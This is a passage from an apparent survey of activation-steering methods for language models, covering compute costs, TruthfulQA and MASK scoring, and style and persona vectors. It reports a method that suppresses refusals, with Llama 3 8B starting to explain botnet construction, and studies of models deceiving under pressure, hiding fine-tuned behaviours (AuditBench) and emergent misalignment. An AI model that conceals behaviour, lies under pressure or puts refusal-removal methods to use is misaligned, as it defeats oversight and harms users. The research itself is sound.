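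Steering every token may also be unnecessary. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steer only a short span starting at the last token of the prompt. Later tokens can still attend to the altered ones, so the change can keep influencing the text, much as an instruction in the prompt does. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, changing one existing token gives an attention head the same output as adding a token to the prompt. Their proof holds the rest of the context fixed and does not show that the whole model would behave identically.

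In their tests on four models and five tasks, steering only a short span, sometimes a single token, often kept much of the effect of steering throughout and did less damage to general abilities. It even influenced the format of final answers after a stretch of reasoning, well after the steering had stopped. Panickssery and colleagues had suggested something similar for CAA, expecting the model to tolerate stronger steering at fewer positions.

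### The cost of running a steered model

A model with 7 billion parameters performs roughly 14 billion arithmetic operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. CAA adds a vector of 4,096 numbers to the residual stream, which takes 4,096 additions per token, about one for every 3.4 million operations in the forward pass.

Herbster and colleagues measured how adding a fixed vector affects speed and memory use in Llama-3.3-70B, running one prompt at a time on four H100 GPUs. The model took 60.88 milliseconds per token without steering and 60.62 with it, so any slowdown was smaller than the measurement noise. Memory use rose from 141.7 to 142.0 gigabytes. They did not test a server that handles many requests at once.

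ITI can run without any extra steps at all. Since Q(l, h) is a matrix, the sum in the ITI formula splits into two parts:

Σ Q(l, h)·[o(l, h) + α·σ(l, h)·θ(l, h)] = Σ Q(l, h)·o(l, h) + α Σ σ(l, h)·Q(l, h)·θ(l, h)

The first part is the layer's normal output. The second contains no activations, so it is the same for every token. One can compute it in advance and store it as the layer's bias, a constant vector that the layer adds to its output:

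bias(l) = α Σ σ(l, h)·Q(l, h)·θ(l, h)

Each layer needs only one such vector, no matter how many of its heads ITI steers. The edited model then runs on ordinary software. Li and colleagues have published a version of Llama 2 7B made this way.

A bias acts on every token that passes through the layer, including those in the prompt. Storing ITI as a bias therefore changes how the model processes the question as well as how it writes the answer. One could store a CAA vector as a bias too, but it would then also act on the prompt, which CAA otherwise leaves unchanged. Varying the strength between requests is also less convenient with a bias, because each change means editing the model again.

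Reading an answer with CCS requires running the model on both texts in the pair, whereas a supervised probe needs only one. The two texts usually differ only in the last word, so with a decoder-only model, software can reuse the computation for the shared question and process only the second answer instead of doing a full second run.

### Set-up, search and access

Panickssery and colleagues report that computing a CAA vector takes less than five minutes on one GPU, because it requires only forward passes. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on 1,000 examples took them ten minutes on two GPUs.

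Searching for a layer and a strength can take much longer. Testing 32 layers with two multipliers on 50 multiple-choice questions requires 3,200 runs for each behaviour, but each run produces only one letter. Searching with written answers takes more computation. Testing Herbster and colleagues' full range of 80 layers and five strengths on all 112 of their honesty scenarios requires 44,800 replies, and a judge must score each one.

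They suggest concentrating on the middle layers, reusing the same range of strengths for different traits and testing on fewer prompts. But a new model still needs its own search, because the best layers were 29% to 40% of the way through Llama and halfway through Qwen. With a fixed vector, small changes in layer or strength could also make the results much worse.

All three methods require access to a model's activations, so someone who can only send text to a closed model cannot use any of them. Storing ITI's vector as a bias also requires access to the model's weights.

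### Letting the activation set the strength

CAA makes the same push whether or not the model already shows the behaviour. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, replace this fixed push with a fixed destination. Let r⁺ and r⁻ be the average activations with and without the behaviour, and let r = r⁺ − r⁻. Their method, affine concept editing, changes an activation v to

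v′ = v − proj(v) + proj(r⁻) + α·r

where proj(v) is the part of v that lies along r. The formula removes this part and puts a chosen amount in its place. At α = 0, the activation has the average level found in examples without the behaviour, and at α = 1 it has the average level found in examples with it.

Suppose these two levels are 0 and 1 for refusal, and that a harmful request puts the model at 0.9 and a harmless one at 0.1. Subtracting 0.5 with CAA gives 0.4 and −0.4, so the model may still refuse the harmful request. Affine editing with α = 0 puts both at 0. In one example with this setting, Llama 3 8B gave career advice and began to explain how to build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. At α = 1, it refused both requests.

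Control was not perfect, and values slightly beyond 0 and 1 worked best. Marshall and colleagues also point out that such complete control isn't always desirable, since someone who wants a model to be only somewhat more cautious would still want it to distinguish between the two requests. In a 7B model, finding and replacing the part along r takes only about 16,000 operations per token, roughly a millionth of the forward pass. But the change depends on the activation, so a constant bias can't reproduce it.

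Herbster and colleagues' methods also check whether a token needs steering at all. They train a logistic classifier on 50 pairs of responses for each trait and use its decision boundary as a threshold, m. For each token, they compute ρ, its position along the classifier's direction. If ρ is at or above m, they leave the token alone. Otherwise, they apply one of two rules:

- Steer-to-Target-Projection moves the token to μ⁺ + α·σ⁺, where μ⁺ and σ⁺ are the mean and standard deviation of the positive examples along the direction.
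- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection adds 2α(m − ρ), so tokens further below the threshold receive a larger push.

With the mirror rule, α = 1 reflects a token across the threshold. If the threshold is 0, a token at −1 moves to 1. For honesty, Herbster and colleagues used α = 4, which would move that token to 7 but a token at −0.1 only to 0.7. With the target rule they used α = 36, which sets the target 36 standard deviations above the positive mean. This is probably less extreme than it sounds, because they computed the standard deviation from averages over whole responses, which vary less than individual tokens.

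Neither rule measurably slowed the model, which took 60.84 milliseconds per token with the target rule and 61.29 with the mirror rule. Their main advantage over a fixed vector was less damage to the model's other abilities, not greater honesty. This advantage depends on a well-placed threshold. In Llama, many tokens from ordinary prompts fell near or below the honesty threshold, so the target rule also changed tokens that needed no correction.

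### Protecting attention

Steering can also make a model overlook information it needs in the prompt. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards power-seeking and then gave it school maths problems. In one case, the model wrote that the cost of a pizza was missing, although it was given in the problem.

They trace such mistakes to attention. An attention head compares a query vector q from the current token with a key vector k from each token in the context, and attends most to the tokens with the highest scores, q·k/√d, where d is the length of the vectors. Luo and colleagues study a type of steering that adds λr to the query, where r is the steering vector and λ its strength. This changes the difference between the scores of tokens a and b by

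λ·r·(k_a − k_b)/√d

If the change is zero for every pair of tokens, attention stays the same. Otherwise, some tokens gain attention and others lose it. In ordinary tasks, fewer than 30 of about 250 tokens received 80% of a head's attention, and steering often moved attention away from these tokens to the rest.

Preventing every shift would protect the model's abilities but also remove most of the steering effect. Luo and colleagues' method, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), therefore blocks only shifts from important tokens to unimportant ones:

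1. Run the unsteered model on ordinary tasks. For each head, separate the few tokens that receive 80% of the attention from the rest.
2. Compute the differences between the keys of the two groups, and find the few directions that account for 90% of their squared length.
3. Remove these directions from the steering vector in the 20% of heads where steering would disturb attention most.

The unsteered model's combined score on TruthfulQA was 46.1. Steering raised it to 66.1 without SKOP and 65.9 with it. Steering also lowered accuracy on the maths problems from 75.2% to 22.5% without SKOP, and to 66.6% with it.

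The heads that SKOP protects also had more influence on the target behaviour than the heads that best separated positive from negative examples. This is a reason to doubt that probe accuracy, which ITI uses, is the best way to choose heads, although the comparison involved steering queries, whereas ITI steers head outputs.

SKOP's preparation takes less than five minutes on one GPU for 4,000 examples, and the results can be reused for any steering task on the same model. Luo and colleagues report that steering then requires one extra matrix-vector multiplication for each protected head. In Llama 3.1 8B, that would be about 0.04% of the computation in a forward pass. This multiplication seems avoidable, because the matrix and the steering vector are both fixed and could be multiplied in advance. Extending the method to CAA would be harder, because adding a vector to the residual stream changes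 the queries, keys and values together, as well as the input to the multilayer perceptrons.

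## What steering has done for truthfulness and honesty

A steered model can do better on a truthfulness test for several reasons. It may choose a true answer where it used to choose a false one. Steering adds no facts, so this would mean that the model makes better use of the information it already has. It may state something that it already represented as true but would otherwise have denied or left out. Or it may commit to an answer less often. Many scores don't separate these changes, including the combined score on TruthfulQA, the benchmark behind most claims about ITI.

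### How TruthfulQA scoring works

Researchers run TruthfulQA in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, the model earns a point if it assigns the highest probability to a true answer from a list of candidates. In the generation version, the model writes its own answer and two judge models grade it. Li and colleagues used fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 as judges, one to grade whether each answer was true and the other whether it was informative.

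The truth judge penalises only false claims, so a model that declines to answer loses points only on informativeness. But a short denial can probably score well with both judges. "No, that is a myth" is a true and relevant reply to many of the questions, so a vector that makes a model more likely to deny things could raise the combined score without improving the model's knowledge.

Li and colleagues checked the judges by grading answers from LLaMA-7B by hand, without knowing which came from the steered model. The judges had slightly overestimated how many answers were true and underestimated how many were informative, but they did not seem to favour either version of the model.

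Later studies use other judges and don't all compute the combined score in the same way, so combined scores from different studies are hard to compare. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used two fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 7B as judges, which rated 88.6% of one model's answers true and 39.2% informative. Multiplying the two rates gives 34.7%, but the paper's combined score is 27.9%, which appears to be the share of answers that were both true and informative. That share is lower than the product because uninformative answers are nearly always rated true.

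Li and colleagues emphasise that avoiding misconceptions is only one kind of truthfulness. The benchmark also dates from 2021, so its questions and answers may be in newer models' training data. Many models now have little room to improve on truth alone. In 2023, unsteered LLaMA-7B gave true answers to 31.6% of the questions, whereas the six instruction-tuned models that Wang and colleagues tested scored between 82% and 94% before steering, though with different prompts and judges.

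### ITI's results in 2023

The best-known results for ITI come from Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. Li and colleagues computed the directions from one half of TruthfulQA and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves. The informative share is again the combined score divided by the truth rate.

| Model | True*informative (%) | True (%) | Informative (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
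|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 32.5 | 32.7 | 99 | 27.8 |
| Alpaca with ITI | 65.1 | 66.6 | 98 | 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 | 55.6 | 93 | 33.3 |
| Vicuna with ITI | 74.0 | 88.6 | 84 | 38.9 |

In their abstract, Li and colleagues describe Alpaca's rise from 32.5% to 65.1% as a gain in truthfulness. These scores combine truthfulness and informativeness, but the truth rate alone rose by about as much. With steering, 98% of Alpaca's answers were still informative, so the gain did not come from declining to answer. Steering did make Vicuna more evasive, raising its share of uninformative answers from one in fourteen to about one in six.

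Multiple-choice accuracy rose much less, by 4.1 points for Alpaca and 5.6 for Vicuna. One reason may be that this version is stricter. A true answer has to be more probable than every false one in the benchmark's exact wording, and a model can assign a wording low probability for reasons unrelated to truth. Another may be that ITI mostly changed the kind of answer the models wrote, for example by making denials more common, and had less effect on which claims they rated more probable. The scores don't show how much each explanation contributes.

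In LLaMA-7B, ITI raised the combined score in most of the question categories, with no clear pattern in which ones gained most.

Li and colleagues also applied the TruthfulQA directions, without adjusting anything, to three other benchmarks: Natural Questions (real Google queries), TriviaQA (trivia questions) and MMLU (exam-style questions in 57 subjects).

| Model | Natural Questions (%) | TriviaQA (%) | MMLU (%) |
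|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 46.6 | 89.6 | 35.7 |
| LLaMA-7B with ITI | 51.3 | 91.1 | 40.2 |

All three tests compare fixed answers, so a model can't score higher by writing "I have no comment". This makes them better evidence that ITI changes which answers a model favours than the generation scores are, but the gains are small. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, GPT-4 wrote a plausible false answer to compete with the true one. If these were the only two options, guessing would score 50%, so on Natural Questions the model went only from slightly preferring the falsehoods to no longer preferring them. That gain of 4.7 points is still too large to be chance, because with 3,610 questions the standard error of each score is about 0.8 points. Li and colleagues think MMLU benefited because its questions resemble those in TruthfulQA, so part of the MMLU gain may come from handling the format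 better.

### CAA on hallucination and sycophancy

Panickssery and colleagues tested two CAA vectors related to truthfulness, one for hallucination and one for sycophancy. The multiple-choice score is the average probability that the model assigns to the answer that shows the behaviour, so lower is better for both. The table gives the scores for Llama 2 13B Chat on 50 questions per behaviour.

| Vector | Subtracted | No steering | Added |
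|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The hallucination vector could both cause and prevent hallucination, but it was twice as effective at causing it. The sycophancy vector lowered the score whether Panickssery and colleagues added or subtracted it. In the 7B model, the score also fell both ways, from 0.69 to 0.62 when they added the vector and to 0.54 when they subtracted it. Perhaps steering in either direction brings the probabilities of the two answer letters closer together in these models, which would pull the scores towards 0.5.

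Both vectors had the intended effect on written answers, which GPT-4 rated from 0 to 10 for each behaviour. The 7B model's average hallucination rating was 3.28 without steering, 3.84 with the vector added and 2.60 with it subtracted. The corresponding sycophancy ratings were 0.58, 1.26 and 0.26. The sycophancy vector had failed on multiple choice but worked on these open questions, although the unsteered model had little sycophancy to remove.

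One of the hallucination examples is a question about the traditional filling for Mexican tacos, with the false premise that they are often made with pages from old books. The model invented a dish called "tortas de libros" and described its ingredients when the vector was added, but rejected the premise and explained that tacos use corn or flour tortillas when it was subtracted. The model presumably had the correct information about tacos in both cases, and steering changed whether it contradicted the user.

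Results on MMLU also suggest that subtracting the hallucination vector does not improve a model's knowledge. Llama 2 13B Chat gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering, 0.57 with the vector subtracted and 0.64 with it added. For most of the other CAA vectors, subtraction lowered this probability by 0.02 to 0.05, so part of the drop may come from steering disrupting the model generally.

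Panickssery and colleagues used the sycophancy vector to test whether models repeat misconceptions because they expect users to hold them. If so, making a model less sycophantic should improve its TruthfulQA score. They gave the 13B model one true and one false answer to each question. The average probability of the true answer was 0.60 without steering, 0.62 with the vector subtracted and 0.57 with it added. In the 7B model, subtracting the vector raised the average by 0.01 and adding the vector lowered it by 0.05. Subtraction raised the 13B model's score from 0.73 to 0.84 on questions about misinformation but lowered it from 0.72 to 0.66 on questions about religion. The direction of the average effect fits the hypothesis, but Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is small.

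The pattern on Llama 2 does not hold for every model. When Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) applied CAA to Gemma-2-9B-IT in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, the sycophancy vector worked but the hallucination vector had little effect. They reported the better of two steering strengths in each direction. The sycophancy score moved from 0.53 down to 0.35 or up to 0.72, and the hallucination score moved from 0.29 down to 0.24 or up to 0.30.

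### Choosing a direction for each input

ITI and CAA apply the same vector to every question. Wang and colleagues argue that this is too crude, because true answers include confident statements, careful hedges and refusals, which may occupy different parts of activation space. Their method, IDEEA, builds several directions for each attention head and picks one according to the current activation:

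1. Choose the most accurate heads with probes, as in ITI. For each head, sort the activations on true answers into a few clusters, and sort those on false answers into the same number. The researchers tried between two and six.
2. Pair each false cluster with one true cluster and draw a direction from the centre of the first to the centre of the second. Among all possible pairings, keep the one whose directions are most alike, measured by average cosine similarity.
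3. During generation, choose one of these directions for each token and add it at ITI's usual scale, α·σ. One version picks the direction with the smallest component at right angles to the current activation. Another picks the direction belonging to the nearest cluster.

Suppose a head's false answers form clusters centred on (0, 0) and (4, 0), and its true answers form clusters centred on (0, 2) and (6, 1). One pairing gives the directions (0, 2) and (2, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.45. The other gives (6, 1) and (−4, 2), which point in nearly opposite directions, so IDEEA keeps the first. If all the clusters are the same size, the ordinary mean difference is (1, 1.5). Adding it moves the false clusters to (1, 1.5) and (5, 1.5), neither of which is the centre of a true cluster. Shifting each false cluster by its own direction, at full length, would centre it exactly on a true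 one.

Wang and colleagues compared IDEEA with other methods on six models of 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families. They split the test questions into five parts and scored each method on each part after tuning its settings on the other four. The other methods included Spectral Editing of Activations (SEA), which keeps the parts of an activation that vary with activations on true answers and removes the parts that vary with activations on false ones. The first four columns below are averages over the six models, calculated from the paper's results. The IDEEA row is for the first version in step 3.

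| Method | True (%) | Informative (%) | True and informative (%) | True among informative (%) | Average relative gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 87.1 | 72.8 | 60.1 | 82 | – |
| CAA | 87.5 | 78.5 | 66.1 | 84 | 10.8 |
| ITI | 90.4 | 75.9 | 66.4 | 88 | 16.2 |
| SEA | 89.5 | 81.0 | 70.7 | 87 | 17.4 |
| IDEEA | 90.4 | 84.5 | 75.2 | 89 | 34.2 |

On average, ITI and IDEEA produced true answers equally often. IDEEA did better almost entirely because more of its answers were informative, so it is better described as less evasive than as more truthful. All four methods also raised the share of informative answers that were true, which is the closest measure of knowledge in these figures, though CAA raised it by only about two percentage points.

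The relative gains depend heavily on the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, whose combined score was 27.9% without steering. IDEEA roughly doubled it to 57.2%. Without this model, the average gain would be 6% for ITI, 12% for CAA, 20% for IDEEA and 21% for SEA. The second version of IDEEA gained an average of 28.5% over all six models. One of the two IDEEA versions scored highest on four models, and SEA scored highest on the other two, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

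The comparison may also underrate ITI. Wang and colleagues tried strengths of 2, 4 and 6, whereas Li and colleagues had found that 15 to 20 worked best for the original LLaMA. When Wang and colleagues tuned ITI on all the test questions together, the best strength for three of the six models was 6, the highest they tried, so a higher strength might have worked better for those three.

The pairing step seems to help. When Wang and colleagues matched each activation to its nearest true cluster and nearest false cluster independently, the combined score was lower than the nearest-cluster version's on all six models, by 3.3 points on average.

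### When steering makes answers emptier

On Llama 2 7B, ITI raised the truth rate from 93.7% to 95.7% but lowered the combined score from 56.7% to 50.9%. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, nearly every answer that the judges called false was informative, so one can sort the answers into three groups: false, uninformative, and both true and informative. The figures for these groups in each row add up to roughly 100%, without adding refusals separately, since the uninformative group already includes them.

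| Method | False (%) | Uninformative (%) | Refusals (%) | True and informative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.3 | 37.0 | 36.5 | 56.7 |
| ITI | 4.3 | 45.1 | 30.6 | 50.9 |
| CAA | 7.6 | 17.0 | 15.4 | 75.7 |
| SEA | 1.8 | 10.9 | 7.6 | 87.3 |
| IDEEA | 7.1 | 15.2 | 8.1 | 78.5 |

Wang and colleagues attribute ITI's lower score to a rise in refusals, but in their own figures, refusals fell from 36.5% to 30.6%. The share of answers that were uninformative but not recognisable as refusals rose from under 1% to about 14%. The same thing happened on Llama 3 8B, where ITI reduced refusals from 18.7% to 0.3% while uninformative answers rose from 20.8% to 27.6%. These answers could be vague, garbled or refusals in unusual words. These results are a problem for their explanation that a single direction tends to push chat models into refusing. The drop in the combined score on Llama 2 7B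 is also uncertain, because ITI's score had a standard deviation of 6.9 points across the five test groups.

CAA and IDEEA had the opposite effect on this model. Both made it less cautious, although the aim was to make it more truthful. With either method it answered many more questions, and false answers became only slightly more common. Among informative answers, 90% were true without steering, 91% with CAA and 93% with IDEEA. The model therefore seems to have known the answers to many of the questions it declined without steering.

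Small tests make such changes hard to detect. Pham and colleagues evaluated steering on about 40 TruthfulQA questions, so each answer changes the truth rate by about 2.5 points. A mean-difference method raised Gemma-2-2B's combined score from 38.5% to 40.6% but lowered its truth rate from 70.0% to 62.5%. Their own method, which adds the mean difference after randomly mapping activations into a larger space, raised the combined score to 42.7%, but these differences amount to only a few answers.

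### Honesty under pressure

The MASK benchmark tries to separate lies from mistakes by asking a model about the same fact twice and comparing the answers. A neutral question establishes what the model believes, and a second prompt gives it a reason to say something else. For example, a model might answer that a product is unsafe when asked neutrally, then have to answer a customer while playing the manufacturer's spokesperson.

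Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, used MASK to test whether it helps to spread a vector over many layers. They gave a model pairs of prompts telling it to act as if it were honest or dishonest, and used PCA on the differences in activations to find a direction for each layer. They then added every layer's direction with a strength proportional to

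α(ℓ) = exp(−(ℓ − μ)²/2σ²)

where ℓ is the layer, μ is the layer with the strongest push and σ sets how widely the push spreads. With μ = 16 and σ = 4, layer 16 gets the full strength, layers 12 and 20 get 61% of it, and layers 8 and 24 get 14%. The table compares this schedule with steering at the best single layer. The scores are percentages.

| Model | No steering | Single layer | Depth schedule |
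|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.0 | 29.3 | 31.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.1 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 28.2 | 28.2 | 34.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |

The schedule made all seven models more honest and beat single-layer steering on every model except Mistral. Single-layer steering made two of the Qwen models less honest than they were without steering. Góral and colleagues also tested whether the shape of the schedule matters or only the total amount of steering. On Llama 3.1 8B, the schedule scored 38.0%, while the same total amount of steering scored 24.3% when spread evenly over all layers, 27.6% when spread at random and 11.9% when concentrated in a band around the best layer. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the schedule led by less, scoring 33.9% against 31.2% for an even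 spread.

These figures may slightly overstate how well both kinds of steering work, because the researchers tuned the settings on a quarter of MASK and then reported results for the whole benchmark. Honesty also remained low, with no model scoring above 41%.

The gains look mainly like greater honesty, because MASK judges each model against its own beliefs. But the score measures agreement between the model's answer under pressure and its answer to a neutral question, so it could also rise if steering changed the neutral answer. A model that avoids the question under pressure neither lies nor tells the truth, so a cautious model may look more or less honest depending on how the benchmark counts evasion.

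### One honesty vector in several settings

Herbster and colleagues tested honesty with a system prompt that tells the model to deflect questions about a failure. Each scenario comes with a record of what the model must disclose, and leaving it out counts as dishonesty, so the model could not raise its score by being evasive. The prompt also contains all the facts the model needs. Steering at every token raised Llama-3.3-70B's honesty score from 24 to 75, which is therefore good evidence that steering made the model more candid. The effect lasted through five-turn conversations in which a simulated user asked about one concealed detail after another. Without steering, the model scored about 93 when instructed to be honest, so steering did not fully cancel the instruction to deflect.

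They then applied the same honesty vector in four other settings, using the two rules that steer only tokens below a threshold. The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Setting | Measure | No steering | Target rule | Mirror rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | Honesty score | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Among Us | Games won by the crewmates | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| AuditBench | Hidden behaviours found | About 43% | 80–90% | 80–90% |
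| Model fine-tuned on risky financial data | MASK honesty score | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

On MASK, the target rule cut the share of dishonest answers by about 60%. In a 2025 comparison by Wang and co-workers (unrelated to IDEEA), steering cut dishonesty by only 15% and fine-tuning worked better. Herbster and colleagues attribute the difference largely to their better contrasting examples and careful choice of layer. That is plausible, but the two figures come from separate experiments that did not vary these factors one at a time.

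In the game Among Us, impostors win by lying to the other players, the crewmates. Herbster and colleagues steered only the two impostors. A higher win rate for the crewmates could mean that the impostors became more honest or that they played worse. The target rule damaged Llama's general abilities when it steered towards honesty, so a higher win rate under that rule could reflect worse play. The mirror rule preserved those abilities much better, so the rise in the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 80% under that rule is more reliable evidence that the impostors became more honest.

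AuditBench consists of models that have learned a hidden behaviour through fine-tuning and do not disclose it. An AI investigator questions each model and tries to identify the behaviour. With Herbster and colleagues' honesty steering as one of its tools, the investigator succeeded about twice as often as without steering. The benchmark's own honesty-steering tool had not helped, with a success rate of just under 40%. The hidden behaviour was already in the model, so steering changed whether the model revealed it. Herbster and colleagues computed their vector from Llama before this fine-tuning, so the honesty direction seems to have persisted through it.

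The fourth setting is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning on risky financial data had lowered Llama's MASK score from 56.3% to 46.2%, and steering raised it well above its original level. Making the model more honest about what it believes only partly corrected its other bad behaviour. The share of misaligned answers to general questions fell from 40.7% to 24.2% with the target rule and 20.8% with the mirror rule, compared with zero before the fine-tuning.

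### Models trained to give wrong answers

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers and the other on plausible but incorrect ones. A linear probe separated the activations of the two copies almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.9997). Learning a wrong answer is different from lying, and Zolfaghari does not claim that the copy trained on incorrect answers still knew the right ones.

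The probe's success does not show that it had found a direction for honesty. The probe could also tell apart two copies fine-tuned on random data unrelated to honesty, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, because fine-tuning leaves its own mark on the activations. This mark and the difference between the honest and dishonest copies pointed in different directions, with an average cosine similarity below 0.05. But the honesty probe failed when Zolfaghari reworded the questions. Its AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, whether the rewording involved single words, sentence structure or translation into another language and back. Much of what the probe had learned was evidently tied to the wording of the training questions.

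Zolfaghari then added the difference between the two copies' average activations to the honest copy, to see whether it would give more wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B answered wrongly 53% of the time without steering and 80% with the vector added, but also 78% with the vector subtracted at the same strength. The other models changed little and with no steady trend, and each rate came from only 60 questions. Many of the steered replies that Zolfaghari read were a single word or phrase repeated dozens of times. The scoring still counted these as right or wrong, because it compared each reply with the correct and incorrect reference answers by similarity of meaning.

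The experiment therefore can't show whether steering changed the models' knowledge, candour or caution. It was also a poor test of the direction, because even the smallest vector added was as long as the average activation, five times the relative strength of 0.2 in the example above. Zolfaghari also steered four of the five models at one of the first three layers, where the probe first reached a perfect score, well before the layers where CAA works best.

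## What steering has done for style, tone and persona

In steering research, style means the manner of a text rather than its content, and includes sentiment, emotion, formality, an author's way of writing and the personality a model displays. Style may be easier to steer than truth for two reasons. A cheerful or casual tone shows in most of a text's words, so a vector that pushes every token the same way can produce it. The model also doesn't need to know any particular fact to write that way. If these reasons are right, steering should work well for styles that run through a whole text, and badly for those that need specific words in specific places or knowledge of a specific subject.

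### Style vectors

Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, compute a vector for each style in a labelled collection of texts:

v(s) = ā(s) − ā(other styles)

Here ā(s) is the model's average activation at one layer over the texts in style s, and ā(other styles) is the average over the remaining texts. While the model writes, they add λ·v(s) to its activations at that layer, where λ sets the steering strength. The vector v(s) is a mean difference, as in ITI and CAA, but between unmatched texts. Because it contrasts one style with all the others, they don't need to know which style the model would have used without steering.

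One study steered Alpaca-7B at layers 18 to 20, using restaurant reviews for sentiment, Reddit comments for emotion, and Shakespeare with modern translations for writing style. The prompts included 49 subjective ones, such as "Describe a piece of artwork", and 50 factual ones, such as "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" On subjective prompts, automatic classifiers detected clear shifts towards the target sentiment or emotion. On factual prompts, the scores barely changed, probably because a short factual answer leaves little room for tone. The classifiers measured only tone, so these results don't show that the answers stayed correct.

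Konen and colleagues also trained vectors to make the model reproduce a given sentence. Training took 100 to 150 hours per dataset, compared with at most 8 hours for recording activations, and the trained vectors had a weaker effect on sentiment.

The examples show familiar problems. When the model described a typical family's day in 1980, the positive vector filled the answer with breakfast, lunch and dinner, because the positive texts were restaurant reviews. One of the trained vectors, meant to convey sadness, made the model write about an elderly woman and repeat the word "sadly" over and over. The best steering strength also varied. In one pair of examples, the researchers used λ = 1.6 for Shakespearean English but only 0.8 for modern English, presumably because the model already writes modern English.

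### What readers noticed

*The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* tested style vectors with human readers, because a classifier can register changes that no reader would notice. The researchers computed vectors for six emotions from about 54,000 Reddit comments and added them at every layer of a version of Llama 3 8B. The number of comments ranged from 814 for fear to 19,440 for joy. The researchers did not reweight the emotions for this imbalance, so the vectors may partly reflect how common each emotion was in the data.

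The 190 participants in the final sample had first passed a test of recognising emotions in text. Each read 48 answers to one of 19 prompts, covering the six emotions at eight steering strengths from 0 to 0.35. They rated every answer from 0 to 7 for each emotion and for how easy it was to understand. The table gives the average rating for the emotion the vector targeted, and the correlation between readers' ratings and an automatic classifier's scores across the eight strengths.

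| Emotion | No steering | λ = 0.35 | Correlation with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.985 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.973 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.971 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.813 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.758 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.157 |

Steering worked for every emotion except surprise. Surprise had 5,839 comments, while disgust and fear, which changed most, had fewer than 900 each, so the amount of data doesn't explain the exception. The large effect sizes in the study's abstract, 0.616 for disgust and 0.540 for fear, measure how much the ratings depended on which emotion the vector targeted. The effect sizes for steering strength are smaller, at 0.291 and 0.113.

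Answers steered toward an emotion stayed about as easy to understand up to a steering strength (λ) of 0.15 to 0.2. Above that they became harder to understand, most steeply for disgust and surprise and only slightly for joy and sadness. These limits apply to steering at every layer, and the same λ would have a weaker effect with fewer layers.

The correlations between the classifier's scores and readers' ratings average 0.776. They measure agreement about emotional intensity, although the abstract describes it as agreement about text quality. Each correlation is based on only eight averages, most of which rise with steering strength, so it can be high even if the classifier and readers disagree about individual texts. The classifier did poorly on texts steered toward anger. Its anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score rose from 0.2 to more than 0.5. Readers also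 noticed more disgust and sadness in these texts, but they recognized the anger as well.

Readers often disagreed with one another. On a reliability scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a single reader's ratings scored 0.24 to 0.43 for the five emotions that steering changed, and averages over ten readers scored 0.71 to 0.87. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) found the same general trend using GPT-4o as an automatic judge. GPT-4o's ratings of emotional intensity rose with steering strength in three models.

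### From a trait description to a persona vector

Labelled texts exist for common emotions but not for most personality traits. In 2025, Chen and co-workers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which require only a written description of the trait. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, both use the method, which works as follows:

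1. A capable language model turns the description into five pairs of opposed system prompts, one eliciting the trait and the other suppressing it. It also writes forty questions that might bring out the trait and a scoring guide for a judge model.
2. The model that the researchers want to steer answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt. They keep the other half for testing.
3. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 100. Moskvoretskii and colleagues keep only coherent answers that match their prompt.
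4. The researchers average the residual stream over the tokens of each answer, and subtract the average for answers without the trait from the average for answers with it.

Feng and colleagues made ten such vectors, one for each end of each Big Five personality dimension. The table gives GPT-4.1-mini's ratings of how strongly six of these traits appeared in the steered answers.

| Trait | Strength −1 | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
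|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Careless | – | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

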